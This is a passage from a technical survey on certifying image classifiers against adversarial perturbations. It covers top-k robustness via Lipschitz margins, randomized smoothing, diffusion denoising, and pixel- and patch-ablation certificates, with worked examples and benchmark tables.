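| Retention of at least e | e-th highest correct score minus the (k − e + 1)-th highest wrong score |
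| Exclusion of h | s_k minus the score of h |
| Set stability | s_k − s_(k+1) |
| Order stability | The smallest of s_1 − s_2, s_2 − s_3, …, s_k − s_(k+1) |

To leave fewer than e correct labels in a list of k, an attacker has to close at least the gap shown in the retention row. Such a list holds at least k − e + 1 wrong labels, and at least one of the e best-scoring correct labels must have fallen below all of them.

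A large gap between scores does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known and small. Brau and colleagues describe an ordinary ResNet-56 network whose first answer on a CIFAR-10 image led by 10.2 points. Changing the image by a distance of 0.07 eliminated that lead. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

### When the list changes for harmless reasons

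Leino and Fredrikson (2021) show in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that set stability is not the natural extension of top-1 certification to lists. Accuracy cannot fall as the list gets longer, because a right answer in the top one is also in the top two. But a model whose top-1 set is stable may have an unstable top-2 set.

The table covers three invented images, with ε = 0.5 and K = 2 for every pair. The gap s_k − s_(k+1) must therefore exceed 1.0 for the top-k set to be certified as stable. The last three columns give the gap minus 1.0.

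| Image | Highest scores | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | beagle 7.0, basset 4.0, bloodhound 3.8, foxhound 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Ox beside a barn | ox 6.0, barn 5.6, fence 3.0, plough 2.9 | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Ginseng root | ginseng 3.0, codonopsis 2.6, balloon flower 2.2, pokeweed 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Suppose no permitted attack can move "beagle" out of first place, but "basset" and "bloodhound" are nearly tied for second. An attacker might swap those two, so a guarantee that the top-2 set stays the same fails, even though the swap wouldn't matter to someone looking for a beagle. The longer the list, the more likely it is that the cutoff after position k falls between two labels with similarly low scores.

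To predict a list, the smoothed classifier of Jia and colleagues compares the sample counts of each pair of neighbouring labels in the ranking, down to position k + 1, and abstains if any pair is too close. It therefore abstains even when only the first and second labels are close, although swapping them would leave the set unchanged.

Leino and Fredrikson respond by letting the cut move. A model has relaxed top-K robustness at an image if its top-k set is stable for at least one k from 1 to K. With K = 3, the beagle image passes with {beagle} or with {beagle, basset, bloodhound}. The ox image passes with {ox, barn}: an attacker may be able to choose which of the two comes first, but cannot bring in "fence". Since both an ox and a barn are in the photograph, either answer is reasonable. (Their printed definition could be read as allowing a different k for each altered image, but the explanation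 and proof use one k for all of them.)

The ginseng image fails the relaxed robustness test at every k because its scores decline in small, even steps. Here relaxed robustness is a stricter requirement than inclusion. "Ginseng" leads "pokeweed" by 1.2 points, so at most two labels can overtake it and it is certain to stay in the top three. That would be enough protection for a product search with scores like these, even though the image would still fail the relaxed test. For a herb app, the image should fail, because at this limit the attacker might be able to put pokeweed, which is poisonous, on any list of two or more labels, while ginseng is guaranteed a place only on lists of three or more. No list length therefore guarantees both that ginseng appears and that pokeweed does not.

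### Certifying without knowing the correct label

Leino and Fredrikson also object that Jia and colleagues count certified images by the radius of the correct label, which is unknown for a new image. One could instead use the smallest radius among the listed labels, but this amounts to set stability and brings back the problem of near-ties.

How much the objection matters depends on what the operator does with the certificate. The operator can estimate what share of future images are protected from a labelled test set, as long as future images resemble it. But accepting or rejecting images one at a time requires a test that works without the correct label.

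Set stability is also preferable in that second case because the operator sees only the image that arrived, which an attacker may already have changed. If the top-k set is certified stable around that image, and the attacker changed the original by no more than the certified distance, the original must have the same set. An inclusion certificate for one label proves only that this label was also in the original set, and the attacker may still have removed the correct one.

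### How the network rejects an image

The mechanism comes from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, who add one extra output, ⊥, to the network. If ⊥ gets the highest score, the network declines to answer. For relaxed top-K robustness, its score is

g_⊥(x) = s_1 − m(x)

where m(x) is the best margin over all k up to K, that is, the largest number in the relevant row of the table of three images. When m is positive, ⊥ scores below the leading label and the network answers. For the ox, m = 1.6 and ⊥ gets 4.4 against 6.0. For the ginseng root, m = −0.6, so ⊥ gets 3.6 against 3.0 and the network rejects the image.

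The extra output also makes training simple. No training image has ⊥ as its correct answer, so ordinary training penalises the network for every image it cannot certify. This penalty pushes the network towards wider gaps and smaller constants. Without a change in training, the certificates would be valid but usually too small to be useful.

On one CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues ran top-1 certification on the entire test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. Smoothing certified more images, 64.2% against 58.4% at a limit of 36/255, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

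Something else has to handle the images a network rejects, and accuracy figures don't show that burden. An attacker may not need to change an answer if forcing a rejection does enough damage. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who tamper with training so that the certifier abstains. The system must then rely on a fallback that may be expensive, need a human operator or give no answer. An attacker can also force some rejections by changing only the image. A certificate at ε guarantees that the set won't change, but a perturbation can still shrink the gap enough that the network rejects the altered image. To prevent this, the original gap must exceed 2εK, twice the usual requirement.

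### Letting the list vary only within a group

Relaxed top-K robustness accepts any stable set, whatever labels it contains. Affinity robustness also requires the stable set to fit inside one of several groups of labels that the operator has approved in advance. Formally, there must be a k and an approved group S such that T_k(x′) = T_k(x) for every permitted x′, and T_k(x) is contained in S. The network tests only the values of k whose sets fit inside a group, and rejects the image if none of them has a positive margin.

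Approving groups of labels is a way to get exclusion without naming a harmful label for every image. A herb app could approve groups of harmless look-alikes and leave every poisonous plant in a group of its own. An attacker might then turn one harmless answer into another, but could not mix harmless and poisonous plants. The app must show only the stable set, because the guarantee does not cover candidates added to fill a fixed list of five.

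Groups may overlap. Leino and Fredrikson tested this outside image recognition, on a network that advises an unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The five possible instructions run from hard left through straight ahead to hard right, and each group consists of two neighbouring instructions. On a certified input, an attack might change "left" to "hard left" but never to "right". The network gave correct, certified advice on 74.9% of inputs at a limit of 0.01 and rejected 19.5%. An earlier method for proving this property averaged 7.6 hours for each input it certified and ran out of time after 12 hours on 16% of inputs. The inputs were synthetic because the original data is not public.

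### What relaxation gained in tests

The image experiments used EuroSAT (satellite images in ten land-use classes), CIFAR-100, and Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet). All used an l2 limit of 0.141, or 36 brightness steps, well below the 0.5 common in work on smoothing. An image counts as certified and correct if the model passes the relevant test and the stable set contains the correct label. When several values of k pass, Leino and Fredrikson use the largest.

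| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified and correct | Rejected | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Top-1 | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top-1 | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
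| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: 20 related groups | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Top-1 | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

Each row uses a different definition of success, so part of every gain comes from an easier test. This matters most on EuroSAT, where a list of three covers three of the ten possible answers.

Still, the details suggest that the mistakes the relaxation allows are often reasonable. The top-1 network rejected 39% of EuroSAT's highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those. In many cases it grouped "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through a field, or with "residential buildings" for a road past houses. On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified sets fell within one of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, although the training did not use those groups.

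Training for the relaxed goal itself also seems to help. If the relaxed CIFAR-100 network had rejected every set that crossed a group boundary, its rejection rate would have risen from 56% to about 66%. A network trained with the groups rejected only 60%.

Without an attack, the relaxed CIFAR-100 network had the correct label in its top five for 70.6% of images, but it could still certify only 36.0%, a wider gap than the top-1 network's. Some of the uncertified images may be like the ginseng root example, where the correct label is certain to stay on the list even though no set is stable. The experiments did not measure inclusion, so the number of such images is unknown.

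### Whether the constants can be trusted

The proof is valid only if the constant it uses is not too small. To compute it, Leino and Fredrikson estimate each layer's stretching factor with the power method, which starts from an arbitrary vector and applies the layer repeatedly until the result settles. Brau and colleagues point out that this method approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

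Tobler and colleagues found worse problems in the software released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. They trained a digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This barely affects the true Lipschitz constants, but it made the software compute tiny ones. The software reported 98.42% certified accuracy on 10,000 test images at a perturbation limit of 1.58, yet the team successfully attacked 8,682 of the certified images. A separate bug made the software certify any image whose labels all had equal scores, even though the ranking is least stable in that case.

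These failures required a deliberately altered network or a specially made image, so they do not show that the figures in the table are wrong. Still, an operator should check someone else's model and code before trusting a certificate from them. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs, and used a method that approaches the constant from above. The replacement handles only simple, fully connected networks.

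The networks in the table are also small by current standards, with two or three blocks of convolutional layers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz-based certification to between one and two billion parameters, where most earlier systems had at most 32 million, and reported gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 1. Those are top-1 results, but the gap rules for lists apply to any network with a known Lipschitz constant. Transformers remain a problem because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

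## How is one correct label certified against small changes to every pixel?

Jia and colleagues presented the first certificate for top-k predictions at ICLR 2020. It gives an l2 radius for classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise. The proof bounds how far an attack can lower the correct label's probability and how far it can raise the probabilities of competing labels.

### How far an attack can move a probability

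Let f be the base model, x the image and σ the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. A noisy copy is x + ε, where every component of ε comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of label i is

p_i = Pr[f(x + ε) = i]

The attacker replaces x with x + δ, where δ has length r.

Nobody knows which noisy images the model would label "beagle", so the proof assumes the worst possible arrangement. The further a noisy image lies in the direction of the attack, the more likely it is to have come from the attacked picture rather than the original, and nothing else about the image affects this. The attack therefore does the most damage if the model answers "beagle" only for the images that lie furthest in the opposite direction. This argument applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best possible statistical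 test. Cohen and colleagues had already used the lemma for top-1 predictions.

Along that single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, which the attack shifts by r. Write Φ(u) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. If a label, or a set of labels taken together, has probability p on the original image, its probability p′ on the attacked image satisfies

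Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) ≤ p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a label at 40% can fall to 22.6% or rise to 59.7%. The method works for large models because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

### Why the competitors share one limit

Suppose the correct label has a probability of 40% and the only two other labels have 30% each. To push the correct label off a list of two, the attacker has to make both of the others more probable than it.

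Applying the formula to the two competitors as one set, with a probability of 60%, gives a better limit than applying it to each label separately. The weaker competitor can have at most half of the set's resulting probability. A label-by-label comparison certifies nothing beyond a radius of 0.068, where the correct label could fall to 34.9% and a competitor could rise to 34.9%. But the attacker can't raise both competitors that far, because the three probabilities would add up to 104.6%.

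Jia and colleagues generalise this argument. Whichever k competitors the attacker promotes, the correct label stays on the list as long as the weakest of them remains below it. The weakest competitor's probability is never above the average of any group among the k, and the formula limits that average by limiting the group's total. For a group of t labels, the limit is lowest when the group contains the t least probable of the k. The attacker does best by promoting the k competitors that are already strongest.

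Let p_l be the probability of the correct label, and let P_t be the sum of the t smallest probabilities among its k strongest competitors. The certified radius R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ) / t

The left side falls as R grows and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution. It is also possible to solve the equation for each t separately and keep the largest radius, because any one value of t is enough to protect the label. When k = 1, the equation reduces to the certificate of Cohen and colleagues:

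R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(P_1)]

### Two worked examples

The table gives the solution for each t, with σ = 0.5 and exactly known probabilities.

| Correct label | Competitors | k | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | 1 | 0.068 | | | 0.068 |
| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | 2 | 0.068 | 0.089 | | 0.089 |
| 0.40 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | −0.032 | | | none |
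| 0.40 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 | 0.257 | 0.110 | | 0.257 |
| 0.40 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 | 3 | 0.348 | 0.334 | 0.211 | 0.348 |

In the first example, Φ⁻¹(0.40) = −0.2533 and Φ⁻¹(0.30) = −0.5244, so the top-1 radius is 0.25 × 0.2711 = 0.068. For k = 2 and t = 2, the competitors have a combined probability of 0.60, and Φ⁻¹(0.60) = 0.2533. If a = 0.2533 + R/σ, the equation becomes 1 − Φ(a) = Φ(a)/2. This gives Φ(a) = 2/3, so a = 0.4307 and R = 0.5 × 0.1774 = 0.089. At that distance, all three labels could have a probability of one third.

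In the second example, a wrong label is ahead before any attack, so there is no top-1 certificate. To push the correct label out of the top two, the attacker must also raise the 10% label above it, so the radius is 0.25 × (−0.2533 + 1.2816) = 0.257. To push it out of the top three, the attacker must raise the 5% label above it as well, so the radius is 0.25 × (−0.2533 + 1.6449) = 0.348. Treating the competitors as a set helps when they are about equally strong, but not here, because including the 45% label raises their average.

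### No larger radius without knowing more about the model

Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius R is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, they construct a base model whose label probabilities satisfy the stated bounds but whose top k no longer includes the correct label. This model gives the correct label only at the points furthest in the direction opposite the perturbation, and divides the remaining space so that all k competing labels become more probable than the correct one.

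The theorem uses a lower bound on the correct label's probability and an upper bound on the probability of each incorrect label. It requires that the lower bound plus the upper bounds for the k strongest incorrect labels be at most 1, and that the lower bound plus the upper bounds for all incorrect labels be at least 1. Exactly known probabilities always meet both conditions, but estimated bounds may break the first because each upper bound is a little too high.

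Although R is tight, an attacker may not be able to succeed just beyond it. The proof of tightness uses an artificial model, and a real network with the same probabilities may withstand much larger perturbations. Proving that it does would require some other fact about the network or a different kind of noise.

### From counts to a certificate

Like Cohen and colleagues, Jia and colleagues estimate the label probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They convert the counts into bounds with the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. If the classifier assigns the correct label to n_l of n copies, the lower bound is the label probability at which a count of n_l or more would occur with chance α. They set α to 0.001.

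The certificate requires such a bound for every label, and all the bounds must hold at once. The Bonferroni correction ensures this by dividing the allowed error equally among the labels. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, each bound may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Jia and colleagues call this procedure SimuEM. They rejected two standard methods for simultaneous intervals. One requires an expected count of at least five for each label, which many ImageNet labels don't reach, and the other guarantees its confidence level only approximately.

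A simpler alternative, BinoCP, estimates only the correct label's lower bound and assumes that each competitor could have all the remaining probability. It spends the whole error allowance on one bound, but it ignores how the rest is divided. Applied to the first example, with counts in exact proportion to the probabilities, the two procedures give these radii:

| Estimate | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
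| Exact probabilities | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| SimuEM, 100,000 copies, 1,000 labels | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| SimuEM, 10,000 copies, 1,000 labels | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| BinoCP, 100,000 copies | none | 0.082 |

For k = 1, BinoCP must assume a single competitor with about 60% of the probability, so it certifies nothing. For k = 2, it beats SimuEM because the two competitors hold all the remaining probability. In the experiments, SimuEM was better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones, where the correct label has nearly all the probability. An operator who computes both radii and keeps the larger should split the allowed error between them.

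A short calculation from the radius equation, which the paper does not spell out, shows what BinoCP amounts to. A label with more than 1/(k + 1) of the probability is certain of a place in the top k, so the correct label is safe as long as an attack cannot bring it down that far:

R = σ [Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(k/(k + 1))]

At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, the correct label needs 84% of the copies for a top-1 certificate, 63% for top-3 and 51% for top-5.

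The general equation has no such formula for t above 1, so the program finds each solution by binary search. It starts from an interval that contains the solution, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the solution, and repeats until the interval is narrower than 0.00001. It takes the lower end so that rounding can't make the certified radius too large. If no value of t gives a positive radius, the program abstains.

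### Keeping a harmful label off the list

Jia and colleagues prove inclusion only. The following condition for exclusion is derived from the same probability bounds but does not appear in their paper.

Let h be the harmful label and q_k the k-th highest probability among all the other labels. If k other labels stay ahead of h on the attacked image, h cannot be in the top k. Each of the k strongest has at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_k) − r/σ) after the attack, and h has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_h) + r/σ). It is therefore sufficient that

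r < (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q_k) − Φ⁻¹(p_h)]

With estimated probabilities, q_k needs a lower bound and p_h an upper bound.

Take the second example as a photograph of a ginseng root, for which the model gives codonopsis 45%, ginseng 40%, balloon flower 10% and the poisonous pokeweed 5%. With σ = 0.5:

| List length | Ginseng stays on up to | Pokeweed stays off up to | Both hold up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.380 | none |
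| 2 | 0.257 | 0.348 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0.348 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

A herb app would do best to show two candidates here. Adding a third would make ginseng harder to push off the list, but pokeweed would then need to outrank only balloon flower to get on it.

The condition is sufficient, but it can understate the radius. For a list of one, pokeweed would have to beat both codonopsis and ginseng, which together have 85%. Limiting how much the two can lose in total raises the exclusion radius from 0.380 to 0.498. If the app issues an inclusion and an exclusion certificate for the same photograph, each with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2%.

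### Results in 2020

Jia and colleagues used networks that Cohen and colleagues had already trained on noisy images: a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The theorem holds for any base model, but without such training most networks recognise too little through the noise to earn useful certificates. The table sets their CIFAR-10 results beside the ImageNet figures given earlier, all at an l2 limit of 0.5 with σ = 0.5:

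| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | | 57.8% | 62.8% |

On ImageNet, the differences between values of k stay about the same as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, they are smaller under attack than without one and shrink further at larger radii.

The confidence level matters much less than the noise level. Changing it barely moves the curves, because with 100,000 copies the bounds widen only slightly as α decreases.

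These are approximate certified accuracies, since about one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. Jia and colleagues show how to correct for this and find the difference negligible.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Later work has mostly improved the base model. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a second network, a denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier to clean up each noisy copy. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as a base model. An operator could therefore certify an existing classifier without retraining it, even if it was available only through an online service. But the denoisers of the time were weak. Certified top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 33% at a limit of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues at their best noise level.

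In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model is trained to remove noise at many strengths, so they picked the step whose noise matched σ, ran the model once, and passed the denoised image to a large off-the-shelf classifier.

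Running the model through all its usual steps produced sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because the model added details missing from the original. Training the denoiser on many noise strengths improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the cleaned images when the denoiser was trained only on that strength, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

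With σ = 0.25, the method reached a certified top-1 accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at a limit of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. At σ = 0.5, the same noise level as Jia and colleagues used, it reached 67.8%, about 21 points above their 46.6%. Some of this gain comes from the classifier, which had 305 million parameters and was trained on additional data. On CIFAR-10, the gain at σ = 0.5 was smaller, from 45.2% to 53.4%, although Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% with less noise and a classifier fine-tuned on cleaned images.

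The low-noise ImageNet model has a certified accuracy of 0% at a radius of 1.0 because 10,000 copies of each image are too few to certify that radius. Even if all the copies receive the correct label, the lower bound on that label's probability at α = 0.001 is 99.93%, which limits the top-1 radius to 0.80. More noise raises this limit, but the denoiser then adds more detail that was not in the original image. At a radius of 3, the diffusion method's certified accuracy was 13.1%, well below that of the best earlier systems.

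### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, address the denoiser's mistakes. For each training image, they search for noise that leads the denoiser to a result the classifier gets wrong, then train the classifier on that result. They report the highest figure at this limit, 74% on ImageNet:

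| Method, at σ = 0.5 | Test images | Certified top-1 accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, as published | 1,000 | 67.8% |
| Same method, rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 62% |
| Same method with a fine-tuned classifier, rerun | 100 | 68% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% |

The lead over the fine-tuned version is six images in a sample of 100, and each figure has a standard error of more than four points. The improvement is plausible, because the same training also helped on CIFAR-10 at every limit from 0.5 upwards. But 71.1% on 1,000 images is the better-supported ImageNet figure.

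Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker could manipulate that choice, so a first smoothed model picks the level and certifies that it stays the same for nearby images. A second smoothed model then classifies the image at that level, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. They report an advantage of 8.6% on ImageNet at a limit of 0.5, with about 60% more computation. Their proof covers only the first answer, but the top-k equation should carry over, because within the first model's radius the system behaves like a classifier with a fixed noise level.

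Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that certification requires. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the diffusion-based method of Carlini and colleagues took about 8.5 times as long as plain randomized smoothing. The paper's own method, which needs less computation, beats every earlier ImageNet baseline in its comparison except those that use diffusion models.

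RRISE trains a second network to predict the label probabilities directly and calibrates its errors on a separate set of images. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee that holds on average over similar images, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the particular image.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the network runs with a formula. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. But the formula treats the network's response to noise as linear. They introduce this approximation for small noise, and smoothing noise is not small. Their confidence bound covers random error in sampling from the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network. They give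 a theoretical argument that the certificates are valid, but their accuracies are not directly comparable with those from the exact method.

### Top-k figures for the newer models

All of these papers report top-1 results, and nobody appears to have published certified top-k accuracy for a diffusion-denoised model. Calculating it would take little extra computation, since the counts used for a top-1 certificate already include the votes for every other label.

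Even without the counts, we can again derive a lower limit on certified top-k accuracy from the published top-1 results. Under the BinoCP formula, going from a top-1 to a top-k certificate adds σΦ⁻¹(k/(k + 1)) to every image's radius. At σ = 0.5 this is 0.337 for k = 3 and 0.484 for k = 5. An image with a top-1 radius of 0.163 therefore has a top-3 radius of 0.5, and one with a top-1 radius of 0.016 has a top-5 radius of 0.5.

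| ImageNet at a limit of 0.5, σ = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, measured | 46.6% | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues, k = 1 measured, others derived | 67.8% | at least 67.8% | at least about 77% |

For k = 5, the derived figure is almost the same as the model's certified top-1 accuracy at radius zero, 77.1%. For k = 3, the relevant point on the top-1 curve is between 67.8% and 77.1%.

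We can check this reasoning against the older network. Its top-1 accuracy at radius zero was about 57%, so the same calculation predicts a certified top-5 accuracy of at least about 57%, and Jia and colleagues measured 62.8%. The calculation misses images whose correct label has less than half the copies but faces only weak competitors, as in the second worked example. The newer model's true top-5 figure is therefore probably above 77%, but someone would have to run SimuEM on its counts to find out by how much.

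## How is a label certified when a few pixels or a patch can change arbitrarily?

When an attacker can change a few pixels or a patch arbitrarily, hiding most of the image works better than adding noise. If a copy of the attacked image hides every pixel the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original with the same pixels hidden, so both get the same label. The proof only has to count the copies that could show a changed pixel.

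### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, introduced this idea for attackers who may change any r pixels. If each copy keeps a random e of the image's d pixels, the chance that it contains at least one changed pixel is

Δ(r) = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e)

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from n. The fraction is the share of selections that miss all r changed pixels. Since the attack has no effect on those copies, it can raise or lower any label's probability by at most Δ(r), regardless of which pixels it changes or how much.

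The network must distinguish blank pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi gave it six numbers per pixel, the three colour values and one minus each of them. All six are zero only for a blank pixel. Another method from the same year filled the blanks with random colours, so its network could not distinguish them from genuine pixels. That method could protect the median ImageNet image against a change to one colour value of one pixel, while Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation protected it against changes to 16 whole pixels.

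### The certified radius for a list

Jia and colleagues presented the top-k version at ICLR 2022. As in the l2 certificate, the k strongest competitors have to share whatever the attacker gains. Let p_l again be the correct label's probability and P_t the sum of the t smallest probabilities among its k strongest competitors. The certified radius is the largest r for which

p_l − Δ(r) > min over t = 1, …, k of (P_t + Δ(r)) / t

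On the left side, we assume that every copy showing a changed pixel had the correct label before the change and loses it afterward. On the right side, we assign all those copies to t competitors and take the competitors' average.

For example, an image has 100 pixels and each copy keeps 10 of them. The correct label has a probability of 0.60, and its only two competitors have 0.25 and 0.15.

| Changed pixels | Copies that show one, Δ(r) | Correct label, at least | Limit on the competitor, k = 1 | Limit on the weaker competitor, k = 2 |
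|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.409 | 0.441 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.327 | 0.523 | 0.337 |

For k = 1, the certified radius is one pixel, because with two changed pixels the strongest competitor might reach 0.441 and the correct label might fall to 0.409. For k = 2, the radius is two pixels. With three changed pixels, an attacker who controls 27.3% of the copies could move them all from the correct label to the two competitors, leaving both competitors at 0.337 and the correct label at 0.327.

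Jia and colleagues call their radius "almost tight". It is exactly tight for k = 1, like the l2 radius, but for longer lists the true limit might be one pixel higher. This uncertainty arises because there are finitely many possible copies (about 17 trillion in the example), so the proof cannot always divide them in exactly the required proportions. The Gaussian proof doesn't have this problem because its noise is continuous.

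A simpler test follows from the inequality if the competitors could hold all the remaining probability. The correct label is then safe when

p_l > 1/(k + 1) + Δ(r)

When each copy keeps 1,000 pixels of a 224×224 image, 9.6% of copies include at least one of five changed pixels. A label must therefore be predicted on 59.6% of copies to be certified as top-1, but on only 34.6% to be certified as top-3.

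### Results for up to five pixels

Jia and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, keeping 1,000 pixels per copy and estimating the probabilities from 100,000 copies of each image. They compared the results with those they got by converting the l2 certificate, for which they used the best of five noise levels in each row:

| Changed pixels | Top-1, ablation | Top-3, ablation | Top-3, converted from l2 |
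|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 74.0% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 73.0% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 69.8% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |

The conversion uses the fact that a change to r pixels has an l2 length of at most √(3r), which is 3.9 for five pixels. An l2 certificate for that length must also cover changes spread over the whole image, which this attacker cannot make. Much of the gap between 69.2% and 9.0% comes from proving more than the threat model requires. On CIFAR-10, the gap at five pixels was wider, 78.0% against 0.4%.

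Going from one changed pixel to five lowers ablation's certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. Ablation lowers ordinary accuracy by more than that, because the network sees only 2% of the image at a time. Levine and Feizi measured top-1 accuracy on 400 ImageNet images. The last column below is calculated from the formula and gives the largest possible top-1 radius, which requires every copy to receive the correct label.

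| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median radius, correctly classified images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 16 | 17 |

The same network without this protection reaches 76.15% accuracy, so keeping only 1,000 pixels lowers accuracy by about 15 points. When the smoothed classifier recognises an image, its votes are usually so one-sided that the radius is close to the maximum. To certify more changed pixels, the operator would have to either keep fewer pixels, which lowers accuracy further, or return a longer list. With 1,000 pixels kept, returning a list of three doubles the maximum radius from 34 to 68.

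On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified labels against a median of 8 changed pixels, while the attack they tried needed to change a median of 31 to succeed.

### Strips instead of scattered pixels

Randomized ablation does not work against a patch. If each copy keeps 1,000 pixels at random and the patch is a square 32 pixels wide, only about one copy in a billion will contain none of its pixels. A copy that instead shows one small, connected part of the image has a good chance of missing the patch, because the changed pixels are all next to each other.

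In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, each copy of the image shows only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide. The strip can start at any of the image's 224 columns, wrapping around at the right edge, so there are 224 copies, and each contributes one vote for a label. A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + 18 strips, so a 32-pixel patch overlaps 50 and cannot change the other 174 votes.

The height of the patch makes no difference because the strips run from top to bottom. A certificate for a 32-pixel square therefore also covers a full-height band 32 pixels wide, or several patches stacked in the same 32 columns. The certificate gives much less protection against scattered pixels, because five changed pixels in widely separated columns can touch 95 strips, nearly twice as many as the whole patch does. An operator worried about both kinds of attack needs both certificates.

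### PatchGuard and comparisons in pairs

An ordinary network does not separate the parts of an image in this way. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, point out that each local feature in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 depends on a region of 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the image. In their tests, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made the network misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet images.

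PatchGuard uses networks whose local features each depend on a small region, which can be a strip or a small square. The number of features a patch can reach in one direction is then

w = ⌈(p + s − 1) / q⌉

where p is the width of the patch, s the width of the region, q the distance between neighbouring regions, and the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, s = 19 and q = 1, this gives the same 50 strips.

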